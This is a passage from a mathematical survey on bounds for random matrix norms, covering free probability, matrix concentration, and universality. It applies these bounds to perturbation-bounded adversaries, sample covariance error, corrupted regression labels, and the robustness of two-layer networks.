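For general Gaussian series, a bound without the spurious logarithm must take into account when the crossing pairings are small. To see what the norm would be without these pairings, one can replace each scalar weight g_k by an independent symmetric Gaussian matrix W_k of size N, with entries of variance 1/N, so that every element a of A_k becomes a block aW_k. Large independent matrices of this kind are far from commuting. On average, tr(W₁W₁W₂W₂) is 1, while tr(W₁W₂W₁W₂) tends to 0 as N grows. The crossing pairings therefore vanish in the limit for any A_k, and the norm of the enlarged matrix tends to a number written ‖X_free‖. The subscript refers to free probability, Dan Voiculescu's theory of random quantities that do not commute.

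This number is computable. For symmetric X, a formula of Franz Lehner gives

‖X_free‖ = inf λ_max(Z⁻¹ + A₁ZA₁ + … + A_KZA_K),

where Z ranges over positive definite matrices and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Choosing Z = I/σ, where I is the identity matrix, shows that ‖X_free‖ is at most 2σ, and it is always at least σ. For a matrix that is not symmetric, ‖X_free‖ is at most ‖E XXᵀ‖^(1/2) + ‖E XᵀX‖^(1/2). For a Gaussian matrix this is √n + √m, the comparison bound again.

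Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*, proved that the original matrix X often behaves like the enlarged one already, a phenomenon they call intrinsic freeness:

E‖X‖ ≤ ‖X_free‖ + C √(vσ) (ln d)^(3/4).

Here C is a universal constant, and v² is the spectral norm of the covariance matrix of the entries of X. Equivalently, v is the largest standard deviation of M₁₁X₁₁ + M₁₂X₁₂ + … over all fixed weights M whose squares add up to 1. If all the entries are independent, v is the largest standard deviation of an entry. It grows when many entries are correlated. The proof moves continuously from the enlarged matrix to a matrix with independent copies of X along its diagonal. Only crossing terms contribute to the change, and √(vσ) bounds them. Bandeira also states the matching lower bound, which he proved with Giorgio Cipolloni, Dominik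 Schröder and van Handel, so the two norms are close.

The correction is negligible when v is much smaller than σ/(ln d)^(3/2). If some entries of a symmetric d × d Gaussian matrix are copies of one another, and no two copies of the same entry share a row or column, this condition holds when the largest group of copies is much smaller than d/(ln d)³. The norm therefore stays near 2√d even with considerable repetition. In a Toeplitz matrix, the longest diagonal is a group of d copies, so the condition fails. It has to fail, because the norm of a Toeplitz matrix does contain a logarithmic factor.

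The parameter v has the flaw that it increases when a matrix is repeated. A block-diagonal matrix made of m copies of the same random matrix X has the same norm and σ as X, but its v is √m times larger. With 1000 copies of a symmetric 1000 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, v rises from 1.4 to 45, which is more than σ, and the 2021 bound becomes worse than Khinchin's.

In October 2026, Bandeira, Kunisky and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Concentration and Equivalent Operators on Fock Spaces*, repaired this with a different parameter κ. For a symmetric d × d Gaussian series,

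E‖X‖ ≤ 2σ + 6κ√(ln d).

The K × K block matrix whose (i, j) block is AᵢAⱼ has largest eigenvalue σ². Reversing each product, so that block (i, j) is AⱼAᵢ, gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue defines κ². When all the A_k commute, the two matrices are identical and κ = σ. Otherwise κ can be much smaller than σ. It never exceeds σ or v. Replacing X with a block-diagonal matrix of copies of X leaves κ unchanged.

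The logarithm comes from the degree of a polynomial. Multiplying a polynomial in the normal variables by g_k gives a part of higher degree and a part of lower degree in the basis of Hermite polynomials. Multiplication by X is therefore the sum of an operator L, which raises the degree, and its transpose Lᵀ, which lowers it. Moving the lowering operators in LᵀL to the right produces two terms. The first is A₁² + … + A_K², which has norm σ². The second contains the products in swapped order, and its norm is at most κ² times the degree. Multiplication by X thus has norm at most 2√(σ² + κ²p) on polynomials of degree at most p. As in Bandeira's proof of Khinchin's inequality, p is about ln d.

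For a 1000 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, made symmetric by doubling its size, κ is at most √2 and the bound is 63.2 + 23.4 = 86.6. This is well below Khinchin's 123, though the comparison bound of 63.2 is better still in this special case. For the diagonal matrix D, κ = σ = 1 and the new bound is 17.8, compared with Khinchin's 3.9. The new bound can exceed Khinchin's, but by no more than a constant factor, so it is worth computing both and using the smaller.

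The same work also sharpens the bound with ‖X_free‖ as leading term. The average norm is at most ‖X_free‖ times

1 + 8r^(1/2) + 8r^(1/3), where r = (v²/σ²) ln d.

For a symmetric Gaussian matrix, this factor is about 3.9 at d = 1000, 1.28 at d = 10⁶ and 1.03 at d = 10⁹. At sizes in common use, the simpler bound is therefore more useful, because its explicit constants matter more than an exact leading term. Nobody has yet proved the cleaner bound E‖X‖ ≤ ‖X_free‖ + Cv√(ln d), which was posed as a question in the 2021 work.

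### Replacing the Gaussian assumption

When the entries are independent, the walk-counting proof uses only their even moments. The bounds of Bandeira and van Handel therefore hold unchanged if bᵢⱼ multiplies a symmetric variable, such as a random sign, whose even moments are no larger than those of a standard normal. For other sub-Gaussian entries with mean 0, the bounds hold up to a constant factor that depends on the tails.

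Many random matrices do not have independent entries but are sums S = X₁ + … + X_N of independent random matrices, for example one for each data point. If every X_k has mean 0 and norm at most B, the matrix Bernstein inequality gives

E‖S‖ ≤ σ√(2 ln(m + n)) + (B/3) ln(m + n),

where σ² is the matrix variance of S. The first term is Khinchin's. The second allows for a few large terms that dominate the sum. Roberto Oliveira and Tropp found the inequality independently in 2009 and 2010. According to *Applied Random Matrix Theory*, neither logarithm can go without further information about the sum.

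Universality theorems supply sharper results by comparing S with the Gaussian matrix Z that has the same means and covariances. Once S is close to Z, every Gaussian bound above applies to it. Brailovskaya and van Handel (2022), in *Universality and sharp matrix concentration inequalities*, proved that the eigenvalues of a symmetric sum lie close to those of Z. The distance is at most of order

(Bσ² ln² d)^(1/3) + B ln d + σ*√(ln d).

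Their proof expands the difference between S and Z in an infinite series. Tropp's *Universality laws for random matrices via exchangeable counterparts* (2026) gives a more elementary proof, which replaces one randomly chosen term of the sum with an independent copy and examines how a function of the matrix changes. Since S and Z have the same first and second moments, only third-order changes matter, and these are small if each term is small.

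For an upper bound alone, *Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix* has explicit constants. When S has mean 0,

E‖S‖ ≤ E‖Z‖ + √(2(B E‖Z‖/3 + σ*²) ln(m + n)) + (B/3) ln(m + n).

For a 1000 × 1000 matrix of random signs, B = 1, σ* = 1 and E‖Z‖ is at most 63.2. The bound is therefore 63.2 + 18.3 + 2.5 = 84, compared with 187 from the net argument. For an n × n matrix, the correction added to E‖Z‖ grows like n^(1/4), up to logarithms, compared with n^(1/3) in the two-sided theorem. The true deviation from 2√n shrinks as n grows, so neither correction is close to optimal.

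The correction becomes large when individual terms are large. Suppose that each entry of a 1000 × 1000 matrix is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise ±√1000 with equal probability. The variance is still 1, so Z is an ordinary Gaussian matrix with norm 63, but B is 31.6. The comparison theorem gives an upper bound of 244, and Bernstein's inequality gives 203. Each row has one nonzero entry on average, but among the 1000 rows and 1000 columns at least one almost always has five or more. The norm is then at least √5 × 31.6 ≈ 71, so the Gaussian prediction of 63 is too low.

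### Heavy tails

An entry with heavy tails takes very large values more often than a normal variable does. The milder kind still has finite moments of every order, as when the tail decays exponentially. Let the entries of a symmetric n × n matrix be bᵢⱼξᵢⱼ, where the ξᵢⱼ have mean 0 and (E ξᵢⱼ²ᵖ)^(1/2p) ≤ Kp^(β/2) for all p. Normal variables have β = 1, and variables with exponential tails have β = 2. Bandeira and van Handel prove that for β ≥ 1 the average norm is at most a constant times

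σ + σ*(ln n)^(β/2).

With exponential tails, √(ln n) becomes ln n, which matches the size of the largest of n such variables. If all the bᵢⱼ are 1, σ is √n and the logarithmic term is negligible for large n, so the norm still scales as √n.

The Gaussian estimate of the spectral norm, 2√n for an n × n matrix, fails when the tail of the entries decays so slowly that their fourth moment is infinite. The norm is at least as large as the absolute value of any entry, and for Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the largest absolute value grows like n^(2/3). At n = 8000, with the entries scaled to variance 1, its median is about 340, while a Gaussian matrix of that size has a spectral norm of about 179.

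With unequal variances, a finite fourth moment is not enough to bound the spectral norm by σ times a power of ln n. Suppose the n diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix are independent with variance 1, and each exceeds t in absolute value with probability of order t^(−α). Then σ is 1, but the norm is the largest absolute entry, which grows like n^(1/α). This eventually exceeds every power of ln n, however large α is. The tails matter more when each row has fewer nonzero entries, because there is less averaging to hide a large one.

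For sums of unbounded matrices, *Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix* has a version that uses a cutoff R in place of B, slightly enlarged. The failure probability then also includes the probability that some term exceeds R. This version works well if a moderate R makes that added probability small. With power-law tails, the required R may be as large as the norm being bounded.

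### Choosing a bound

| What is known about the matrix | Bound on the average norm |
|---|---|
| Independent normal entries, equal variances | Entry standard deviation × (√m + √n) |
| Independent normal entries, unequal variances | σ₁ + σ₂ plus a multiple of σ* of order √(ln min(m, n)), after separating out any very large rows or columns |
| Jointly normal entries, with the matrices A_k known | The smaller of σ√(2 ln(m + n)) and 2σ + 6κ√(ln(m + n)) |
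| Jointly normal entries, with only σ and v known | The same, with v√2 in place of κ (v itself if X is symmetric) |
| A sum of independent bounded matrices, each small | The Gaussian bound for the same covariances, plus the comparison correction |
| A sum of independent bounded matrices, some of them large | Matrix Bernstein |
| Independent entries with exponential tails | σ plus σ* ln n, up to a constant |
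| Independent entries with power-law tails | No Gaussian bound is safe without a finite fourth moment, or with few entries per row. Start from the likely size of the largest entry |

Computing σ first is worthwhile in every row of the table except the last. The root-mean-square norm is at least σ, and the Khinchin bound is only 3.9σ for a 1000 × 1000 matrix. The finer parameters are unnecessary if 3.9σ is small enough for the purpose, and no better theorem will help if σ itself is too large.

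For jointly normal entries, a bound on the spectral norm that fails with probability at most δ can be set at the average norm plus a margin of σ*√(2 ln(1/δ)), where σ* is the largest standard deviation of uᵀXv over fixed unit vectors u and v. Dependence can make σ* much larger than the standard deviation of any entry. In the shared-baseline matrix, every entry has standard deviation 1 but σ* is 22.4, so the margin for a failure probability of 0.001 is 83, compared with 3.7 if the entries were independent.

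## Adversaries with other limits: bounded coordinates, few coordinates, a subspace

The bound ε‖A‖ covers every perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, but many adversaries face a different limit. For example, an adversary may be able to change every pixel of an image, but only slightly, or may control only ten of a thousand sensors. Enclosing the allowed perturbations in a Euclidean ball and multiplying its radius by the spectral norm still gives a valid bound, but the ball also contains perturbations the adversary cannot make.

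### Gaussian width and Chevet's inequality

Let T be the perturbation set and S a set of vectors in the output space. The maximum of yᵀAx over x in T and y in S is the greatest length of Ax if S is the unit sphere, and the largest absolute value of a coordinate of Ax if S consists of the standard basis vectors and their negatives.

Two numbers describe each set. The radius r(T) is the length of its longest vector. The Gaussian width is

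w(T) = E max g·x over x in T,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector. The unit sphere in n dimensions has width E‖g‖, or about √n, and a set with one point has width 0.

For a Gaussian matrix A, Chevet's inequality is

E max yᵀAx ≤ r(S) w(T) + r(T) w(S).

Two unit spheres give √n + √m again. When only S is a unit sphere, the inequality becomes

E max ‖Ax‖ over x in T ≤ r(T)√m + w(T).

Nearly the same comparison argument as for the spectral norm proves this second form. The simpler family is now r g·y + h·x, where r = r(T). Its expected squared differences exceed those of yᵀAx by 2(r² − x·x′)(1 − y·y′), which is never negative because no two vectors in T have an inner product above r².

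Chen and Sen (2020), in *On ℓₚ-Gaussian-Grothendieck problem*, pair Chevet's inequality with a matching lower bound. A lower bound follows from fixing y as the longest vector in S. Then yᵀA is a Gaussian vector whose entries have standard deviation r(S), so the maximum over T alone has mean r(S) w(T). Exchanging the roles of S and T gives r(T) w(S). The true average is at least the larger of these two terms, which is at least half their sum, so Chevet's bound is at most twice the true average.

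The maximum of ‖Ax‖₂ over x in T is an r(T)-Lipschitz function of the entries of A, so by Gaussian concentration it exceeds r(T)√m + w(T) + r(T)t with probability at most exp(−t²/2).

### Every coordinate bounded by ε

Suppose the adversary may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The perturbation set is a cube with radius ε√n, and its width is the average of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is εn√(2/π). Chevet's inequality gives

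ε(n√(2/π) + √(nm)),

or 1798ε for m = n = 1000. Random signs, +ε or −ε on each input, move the output by about 1000ε, and the spectral norm times the radius gives 2000ε. A failure probability of 0.001 adds 118ε to Chevet's bound.

A perturbation that changes each of a thousand coordinates by ε has length 31.6ε, so the radius must include the factor √n. A common mistake is to leave it out and use ε‖A‖, which is only 63ε. Even a perturbation with random signs changes the output by more than that.

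The length of Ax is a convex function of x, so it is greatest at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is +ε or −ε. The same maximum determines the ground state energy of the Hopfield model, a model of associative memory studied in physics. Stojnic (2013), in *Bounding ground state energy of Hopfield models*, derived Chevet's bound for this case and a lower bound with 0.763 in place of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The lower bound uses a comparison in the opposite direction, which replaces yᵀAx by a sum of two independent terms, one depending only on y and the other only on x. The maximum of the x term is the ground state energy of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of disordered magnets, which is about 0.763 in these units. For the 1000 × 1000 matrix, the maximum length is therefore between about 1763ε and 1798ε.

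*Lifting/lowering Hopfield models ground state energies* (Stojnic, 2013) lowers the upper limit to 1783ε by comparing averages of e^(cM), where M is the maximum, instead of averages of M itself. For corners x scaled to length 1 and any c > 0, the result is

E max ‖Ax‖ ≤ (1/c) ln E e^(c max h·x) + (1/c) ln E e^(c‖g‖) − c/2.

This becomes Chevet's bound as c tends to 0, but the best c is positive. A decade later, Stojnic (2023), in *Studying Hopfield models via fully lifted random duality theory*, computed the limiting value for square matrices as 1.7788, or 1779ε, so Chevet's bound is about 1 per cent too high.

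Finding the best corner for a given matrix is NP-hard, whereas a standard routine finds the worst direction v₁ under a Euclidean limit. The adversary can still get close to the largest possible change. For a Gaussian matrix, setting x to ε times the signs of the entries of v₁ produces a change of about 1700ε. The adversary can then repeatedly replace x by ε times the signs of AᵀAx, which never makes ‖Ax‖ smaller.

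The adversary's advantage over random signs is much greater when there is only one output. For a row of weights a₁, …, aₙ, the adversary matches each sign to its weight, as in the earlier single-row example, and changes the output by ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). With Gaussian weights this is about 0.8εn, compared with about ε√n for random signs. For n = 1000, the changes are 798ε and 32ε. With 1000 outputs, an adversary who wants to move any one of them as far as possible picks the row with the largest sum of absolute values and changes that output by about 860ε.

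### Few coordinates

Now let the perturbation have length 1 and at most k nonzero coordinates, which the adversary chooses after seeing the matrix. The best response to a Gaussian vector g is to pick its k largest entries in absolute value, so the width is the average length of those k entries. It is at most √(2k ln(en/k)), which gives

E max ‖Ax‖ ≤ √m + √(2k ln(en/k)).

For k = 10 and m = n = 1000, the bound is 31.6 + 10.6 = 42.2. Replacing 10.6 with the width itself, which is about 9.2, gives the sharper value 40.8. An adversary who can change all the coordinates reaches 63.2.

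With k = 1, the adversary's best choice is the longest column, whose length is about 33.9. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes has the same effect, because the corners of that perturbation set each change a single coordinate.

Bounds over sparse vectors are the basis of compressed sensing. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced the restricted isometry property, which a matrix B has with order k and constant δ if

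(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Bx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k nonzero coordinates. Let B be a Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/m. Chevet's inequality supplies the upper limit on ‖Bx‖ and Gordon's inequality the lower one. Together they put the average extremes within 1 ± w/√m, apart from a negligible correction, where w is the width of the sparse unit vectors.

For the 1000 × 1000 matrix with k = 10, this gives δ of about 0.78, which is not very useful. The logarithm helps more at larger sizes. With a million columns and k = 10, the width is at most 15.8, and about 7700 rows give δ = 0.5 with failure probability 0.001. That matrix sends a subspace of more than 990,000 dimensions to zero, but it shrinks no vector with ten or fewer nonzero coordinates by more than a factor of √2. If two different vectors each have at most five nonzero coordinates, their difference has at most ten,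 so the matrix sends them to different images.

Computing the restricted isometry constant of a given matrix is NP-hard. With 1000 columns and k = 10, a direct check would go through 2.6 × 10²³ submatrices. People who rely on the restricted isometry property therefore usually trust that a randomly drawn matrix has it instead of checking.

### A subspace fixed in advance

If the adversary must stay within a k-dimensional subspace fixed before A is drawn, let U be an n × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Every allowed direction is Uz for a unit vector z in k dimensions, so the worst stretch is the spectral norm of AU. Each row of AU contains the responses of one row of A to k fixed perpendicular directions, so AU is an m × k Gaussian matrix. Its average spectral norm is at most √m + √k, whatever the value of n. For m = 1000 and k = 10, this bound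 is 34.8.

The bound fails if the adversary chooses the subspace after seeing A, because AU may no longer be Gaussian. The adversary can choose a subspace that contains v₁, which makes the worst stretch 63.2 even if k = 1. When the columns of U are v₁, …, v_k, the columns of AU have lengths equal to the k largest singular values, so the first has length about 63 instead of about 31.6.

If the adversary can pick any of N subspaces fixed before the matrix is drawn, taking a union bound adds √(2 ln N) to the bound for a single subspace. Sparse perturbations are an example, since each choice of ten coordinates defines a ten-dimensional subspace. With N = 2.6 × 10²³, the union bound gives 34.8 + 10.4 = 45.2. Chevet's inequality gives a smaller bound, 42.2, because it accounts for the overlap between the subspaces.

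### Other norms and uneven variances

The p-norm of x is (|x₁|^p + … + |xₙ|^p)^(1/p). It is the Euclidean length when p = 2, the sum of the absolute values when p = 1, and the largest absolute value when p = ∞. The p → q norm of a matrix is the largest q-norm of its output over inputs with p-norm at most 1. Chevet's inequality bounds all these norms when the entries have equal variances, but they are harder to bound when the variances differ.

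Let the entries be independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviations bᵢⱼ. Latała and Strzelecka (2025), in *Operator ℓₚ → ℓ_q norms of Gaussian matrices*, settled the order of magnitude for 1 ≤ p ≤ 2 ≤ q ≤ ∞, confirming a conjecture from 2017. Up to factors that depend only on p and q, the average norm is the sum of three terms:

- the largest p*-norm of a row of the bᵢⱼ, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1
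- the largest q-norm of a column of the bᵢⱼ
- the average size of the largest entry of the random matrix

For p = q = 2 this is the earlier theorem about long rows, but the new proof does not use eigenvalues. The tail bound has the same form as for the spectral norm, with a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)) times the largest bᵢⱼ for failure probability δ. The three-term formula also holds for some heavier-tailed entries, including exponential ones, but not for random signs.

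It is still not known how the factors must depend on p and q. In part of the range, the proven factor grows like the 13/2 power of the larger of p* and q. Latała and Strzelecka conjecture that factors of √p* on the first term and √q on the second are enough, as they are when the variances are equal.

The range p ≤ 2 excludes the adversary with bounded coordinates, for whom p = ∞. Adamczak, Prochno and colleagues (2021), in *Norms of structured random matrices*, had already found the right order for this case. With the output measured in Euclidean length and ε = 1, it is the sum of

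√(Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ²) and maxᵤ Σⱼ √(Σᵢ bᵢⱼ²uᵢ²),

where u ranges over output directions. The first term is the root-mean-square output for a sign pattern fixed in advance. The second, times √(2/π), is the most that an adversary achieves on average by pushing the output along one direction fixed in advance. With equal variances, the two terms are √(mn) and n, as in Chevet's bound.

When p = ∞, long rows and columns no longer determine the size of the norm. In a 100,000 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, the largest absolute row sum is about 880 and the longest column has length about 320, yet multiplying the matrix by any vector of ±1 entries gives an output of length about 10,000. Adamczak and colleagues show that the rule can fail in this way for every p and q outside the range p ≤ 2 ≤ q. They also settle the cases where p or q equals 1 or ∞. For the remaining pairs, such as p = 4 and q = 2, their upper and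 lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors, and they conjecture a formula without those factors.

The value of p also affects the shape of the worst perturbation. Chen and Sen studied the maximum of xᵀAx over vectors x of p-norm 1, where A is a square Gaussian matrix. For p = 1, a near-optimal x puts almost everything on one coordinate. For p between 1 and 2, one large coordinate supplies about half of the sum |x₁|^p + … + |xₙ|^p, and the other coordinates, all tiny, supply the rest. For finite p above 2, every coordinate of the optimal x shrinks to zero as the matrix grows.

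### When the spectral norm times the radius is enough

For Gaussian matrices, the spectral norm times the radius is about r(T)(√m + √n), while Chevet's bound is r(T)√m + w(T). The table compares them for m = n = 1000.

| Perturbation set | Perturbation fixed in advance | Chevet's bound | Spectral norm × radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Every coordinate at most 1 | 1,000 | 1,798 | 2,000 |
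| Length at most 1, ten nonzero coordinates | 31.6 | 42.2 | 63.2 |
| Length at most 1, fixed ten-dimensional subspace | 31.6 | 34.8 | 63.2 |

The product is good enough for coordinate-bounded adversaries whatever the shape of the matrix. A perturbation with the signs of v₁ achieves about 80 per cent of the product, so the product is at most about 25 per cent too high. It is also good enough for any perturbation set when m is much larger than n, because r(T)√m is then the main term in both the product and Chevet's bound. For a 10,000 × 1,000 matrix and perturbations with ten nonzero coordinates, the product is 131.6 and Chevet's bound is 110.6.

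The spectral norm times the largest perturbation length is a loose bound when the set of allowed perturbations is narrow and there are few outputs. For a single output and unit-length perturbations in a fixed ten-dimensional subspace, the worst response is about 3.1, a tenth of the spectral norm of 31.6.

We can estimate the width of a set that is not in the table by drawing many Gaussian vectors g, maximising g·x over the set for each one, and averaging the maxima. This maximisation is often easy even when maximising ‖Ax‖ is not. For the cube, it only requires adding up the absolute values of the entries of g.

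## Estimation from data: errors in the worst direction

In statistics the random matrix is often the data itself. Let X be an N × d matrix with one sample per row and one measurement per column. If X is a Gaussian matrix, its singular values bound the error of an estimate from the data. The worst direction matters even without an adversary, because an analyst who searches the data for the direction of greatest or least variance chooses it after seeing X, as an adversary would.

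### Covariance

The covariance matrix of a random vector x with mean 0 is Σ = E xxᵀ. It gives the variance of every weighted sum v·x of the entries of x, which is vᵀΣv. If the rows of X are N samples of x, the sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/N estimates Σ, and vᵀΣ̂v = ‖Xv‖²/N is the average of (v·x)² over the samples.

Suppose that Σ is the identity matrix I. The true variance is then 1 in every direction, and the error in direction v is ‖Xv‖²/N − 1. Since X stretches every direction by a factor between about √N − √d and √N + √d, the errors run from (1 − √(d/N))² − 1 to (1 + √(d/N))² − 1. The upper end is larger in size, so the worst error is about

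(1 + √(d/N))² − 1 = 2√(d/N) + d/N.

For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the errors range from −19 to +21 per cent across directions. In a direction fixed before the data are collected, the error has a standard deviation of only √(2/N), or 1.4 per cent.

For a guarantee that fails with probability 0.001, the bound on the largest stretch rises from 110 to 113.7, and the bound on the worst error to 29 per cent. The error bound is cautious, since Johnstone's limit law gives an average worst error of about 20.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

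The worst relative error is still 21 per cent for every invertible Σ, however unequal or correlated the measurements are. Let Σ^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is Σ. Then X = GΣ^(1/2) for a Gaussian matrix G. With u = Σ^(1/2)v, the estimated variance in direction v is ‖Gu‖²/N and the true variance is ‖u‖². Their ratio depends on u only through its direction. As v ranges over all directions, so does u, so the worst ratio is the same for every Σ.

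Bringing the worst error down to 10 per cent takes about 420 samples per dimension, or 42,000 for d = 100. In a single fixed direction, 200 samples in total give an error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent.

An investor might use 10,000 past returns on each of 100 assets to look for the mix with the least risk. If all mixes whose weight vector has length 1 are equally risky, the one that looks safest will appear to have 19 per cent less variance than it really has. Estimating the variance of the chosen mix from new data removes this bias.

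### Effective rank instead of dimension

A relative error gives a direction with negligible variance the same importance as any other. In many applications the absolute error ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ matters more, and it can be small even when d is far larger than N. It depends on the effective rank,

r = tr Σ / ‖Σ‖,

where tr Σ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the total variance of the measurements divided by the largest variance in any direction. It equals d when all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it.

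Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for Gaussian data the average error is, up to constant factors in both directions,

‖Σ‖ · max(√(r/N), r/N).

The dimension d does not appear, so the result also covers data with infinitely many coordinates, such as random curves. Earlier bounds based on matrix Bernstein or Khinchin inequalities had an extra factor of ln d. When r is at most N, the error is within a constant times ‖Σ‖ · max(√(t/N), t/N) of its average, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

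Chevet's inequality explains why the effective rank appears. Take all directions v in which the true standard deviation √(vᵀΣv) has the same value c. The vectors Σ^(1/2)v then have length c, and the Gaussian width of this set is at most E‖Σ^(1/2)g‖ ≤ √(tr Σ). By Chevet's inequality, the largest ‖Xv‖ over these directions averages at most c√N + √(tr Σ). Dividing by √N, squaring and subtracting the true variance c² gives an error of about

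(c + √(tr Σ/N))² − c² = 2c√(tr Σ/N) + tr Σ/N.

This grows with c, whose largest value is √‖Σ‖. The worst error is then about

‖Σ‖ (2√(r/N) + r/N),

which for Σ = I is the formula used above. The sketch ignores random variation around the averages. Han (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Error of Sample Covariance*, gave a full proof with an extra factor of 1 + C/√r, for a constant C with no stated value, and showed that the constants 2 and 1 in the formula cannot be lowered.

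Consider 10,000 uncorrelated measurements with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000. The variances add up to 9.8 and the largest is 1, so the effective rank r is 9.8. With 1000 samples, the formula gives an error of 21 per cent of the largest variance. With the dimension d = 10,000 in place of r, it would give 16.3 times the largest variance, which is useless.

The formula can still be too large by a factor of 2 when one direction dominates. Its derivation uses the largest c and the full width √(tr Σ) together, but a direction that points entirely along the dominant axis cannot also line up with the noise in the others. The best direction lies halfway between the two, and Han found that it achieves half the value in the formula. Han also studied how much extra variance λ a single direction needs, on top of a variance of 1 everywhere, before it affects the worst error. For d/N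 = 0.01, the worst error stays at 21 per cent until λ reaches 1.1, although the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ starts to increase once λ passes 0.1.

*Precise sample covariance spectral norm error* (Stojnic, 2026) computes the limiting error for general Σ when N and d grow in a fixed ratio. With this result one can calculate, for instance, how much doubling the number of samples reduces the error, which is not possible with a bound whose constants are unknown. In simulations, the prediction was already accurate for problem sizes in the thousands.

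No estimator can do much better than the sample covariance in the worst case. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) considers all covariance matrices with given upper limits on ‖Σ‖ and on the effective rank r, where r is at most N. For a failure probability δ of at least e^(−N), the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order ‖Σ‖√((r + ln(1/δ))/N), which the sample covariance achieves.

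The data need not be Gaussian. According to Vershynin's 2010 notes, a number of samples proportional to d is enough for sub-Gaussian distributions, and a number of order d ln d is enough for much more general ones.

### Corrupted labels

In linear regression, each sample xᵢ has a label yᵢ, and the goal is to find a weight vector w that makes w·xᵢ close to yᵢ. The least squares solution is the w that minimises the sum of the squared differences. If X has at least as many rows as columns and its smallest singular value is positive, this solution is ŵ = X†y, where X† = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the pseudoinverse of X.

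Suppose an adversary sees X and adds an error eᵢ to each label, with a root mean square of at most η. The vector e then has length at most η√N. Since ŵ is linear in the labels, it moves by X†e, whatever the original labels were. The singular values of X† are the reciprocals of those of X, so its spectral norm is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of X, which is about √N − √d. The estimate therefore moves by at most about

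η√N / (√N − √d) = η / (1 − √(d/N)).

For N = 10,000 and d = 100 this is 1.11η, or 1.16η with a failure probability of 0.001.

Random errors move the estimate far less. If the eᵢ are independent normal variables with standard deviation η, the mean squared movement is η² times the sum of the reciprocals of the squared singular values. This averages η²d/(N − d − 1), so the estimate moves by about 0.10η.

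To achieve the maximum, the adversary takes the direction v that X stretches least and adds c(xᵢ·v) to each label, for some number c. The corrupted labels are those that the weight vector w + cv would have produced in place of w, so the least-squares estimate moves by cv. The differences between the labels and the fit do not change, so inspecting them cannot reveal the attack.

The same method works in any direction v and requires a root-mean-square label error of c‖Xv‖/√N. This is about c for a direction fixed in advance, so the adversary can move the estimate by about η without searching for a weak direction. Searching for one adds only 11 per cent. The rest of the advantage over random errors comes from choosing label errors that some weight vector fits exactly. These form a 100-dimensional subspace of the 10,000-dimensional space of label vectors. The part of e perpendicular to this subspace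 does not affect the least-squares estimate, and a random e has only about √(d/N), or a tenth, of its length inside the subspace.

An adversary who puts all of the allowed error on one label, chosen without regard to X, also moves the estimate by only about 0.1η, even though that label is off by 100η. If the number of corrupted labels is limited but the size of the errors is not, a single label can move the estimate any distance.

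The damage grows as the number of weights approaches the number of samples:

| Weights d, with N = 10,000 | Worst label errors | Random label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11η | 0.10η |
| 2,500 | 2.0η | 0.58η |
| 8,100 | 10η | 2.1η |

### Why fitting random labels takes large weights

With more weights than samples, a linear model can fit any labels exactly, including labels that have nothing to do with the inputs. Such a fit requires a long weight vector. Let the entries of the inputs have variance 1/d, so that each xᵢ has length about 1, and let the labels be independent random signs. If w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i, multiplying each equation by yᵢ and adding them up gives

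N = w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N) ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N‖.

The random signs leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so each of the d entries of the sum is normal with variance N/d. The sum has length about √N, and hence

‖w‖ ≥ √N, approximately.

The Lipschitz constant of the linear model is the length of its weight vector w. For 100 samples in 1000 dimensions, the shortest w that fits random labels has a length of about 10.5. A perturbation of length 0.19 can then change a prediction from +1 to −1, although the inputs have length 1. With high probability, no two of these inputs are closer than 1, so some nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant 2 fits all the labels.

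The spectral norm gives a weaker bound that holds for every set of ±1 labels, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the inputs. The label vector has length √N and equals Xw, so ‖w‖ ≥ √N/‖X‖, or about 7.6 here. A similar argument with the smallest singular value shows that no choice of labels needs a weight vector longer than about 14.6.

A partial fit also needs large weights. Suppose the mean squared error is 1 − ε, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. Expanding the square shows that the average of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least ε/2, so the argument above gives ‖w‖ ≥ ε√N/2.

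### The law of robustness for two-layer networks

A two-layer network with k neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x + b_k),

where ψ is a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that any such network that fits N random labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least a constant times √(N/k). About N/d neurons are enough to memorise the labels, but the Lipschitz constant would then be of order √d. Keeping it bounded would take about one neuron per sample.

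A network with N neurons can fit the samples with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the unit sphere. To do this, each neuron responds only to inputs near one sample and outputs that sample's label.

For the activation ψ(t) = t² with no bias terms bᵢ, the proof of the lower bound is the linear argument with a matrix in place of a vector. The network computes xᵀTx, where T is a symmetric matrix of rank at most k. If it fits all the labels, then

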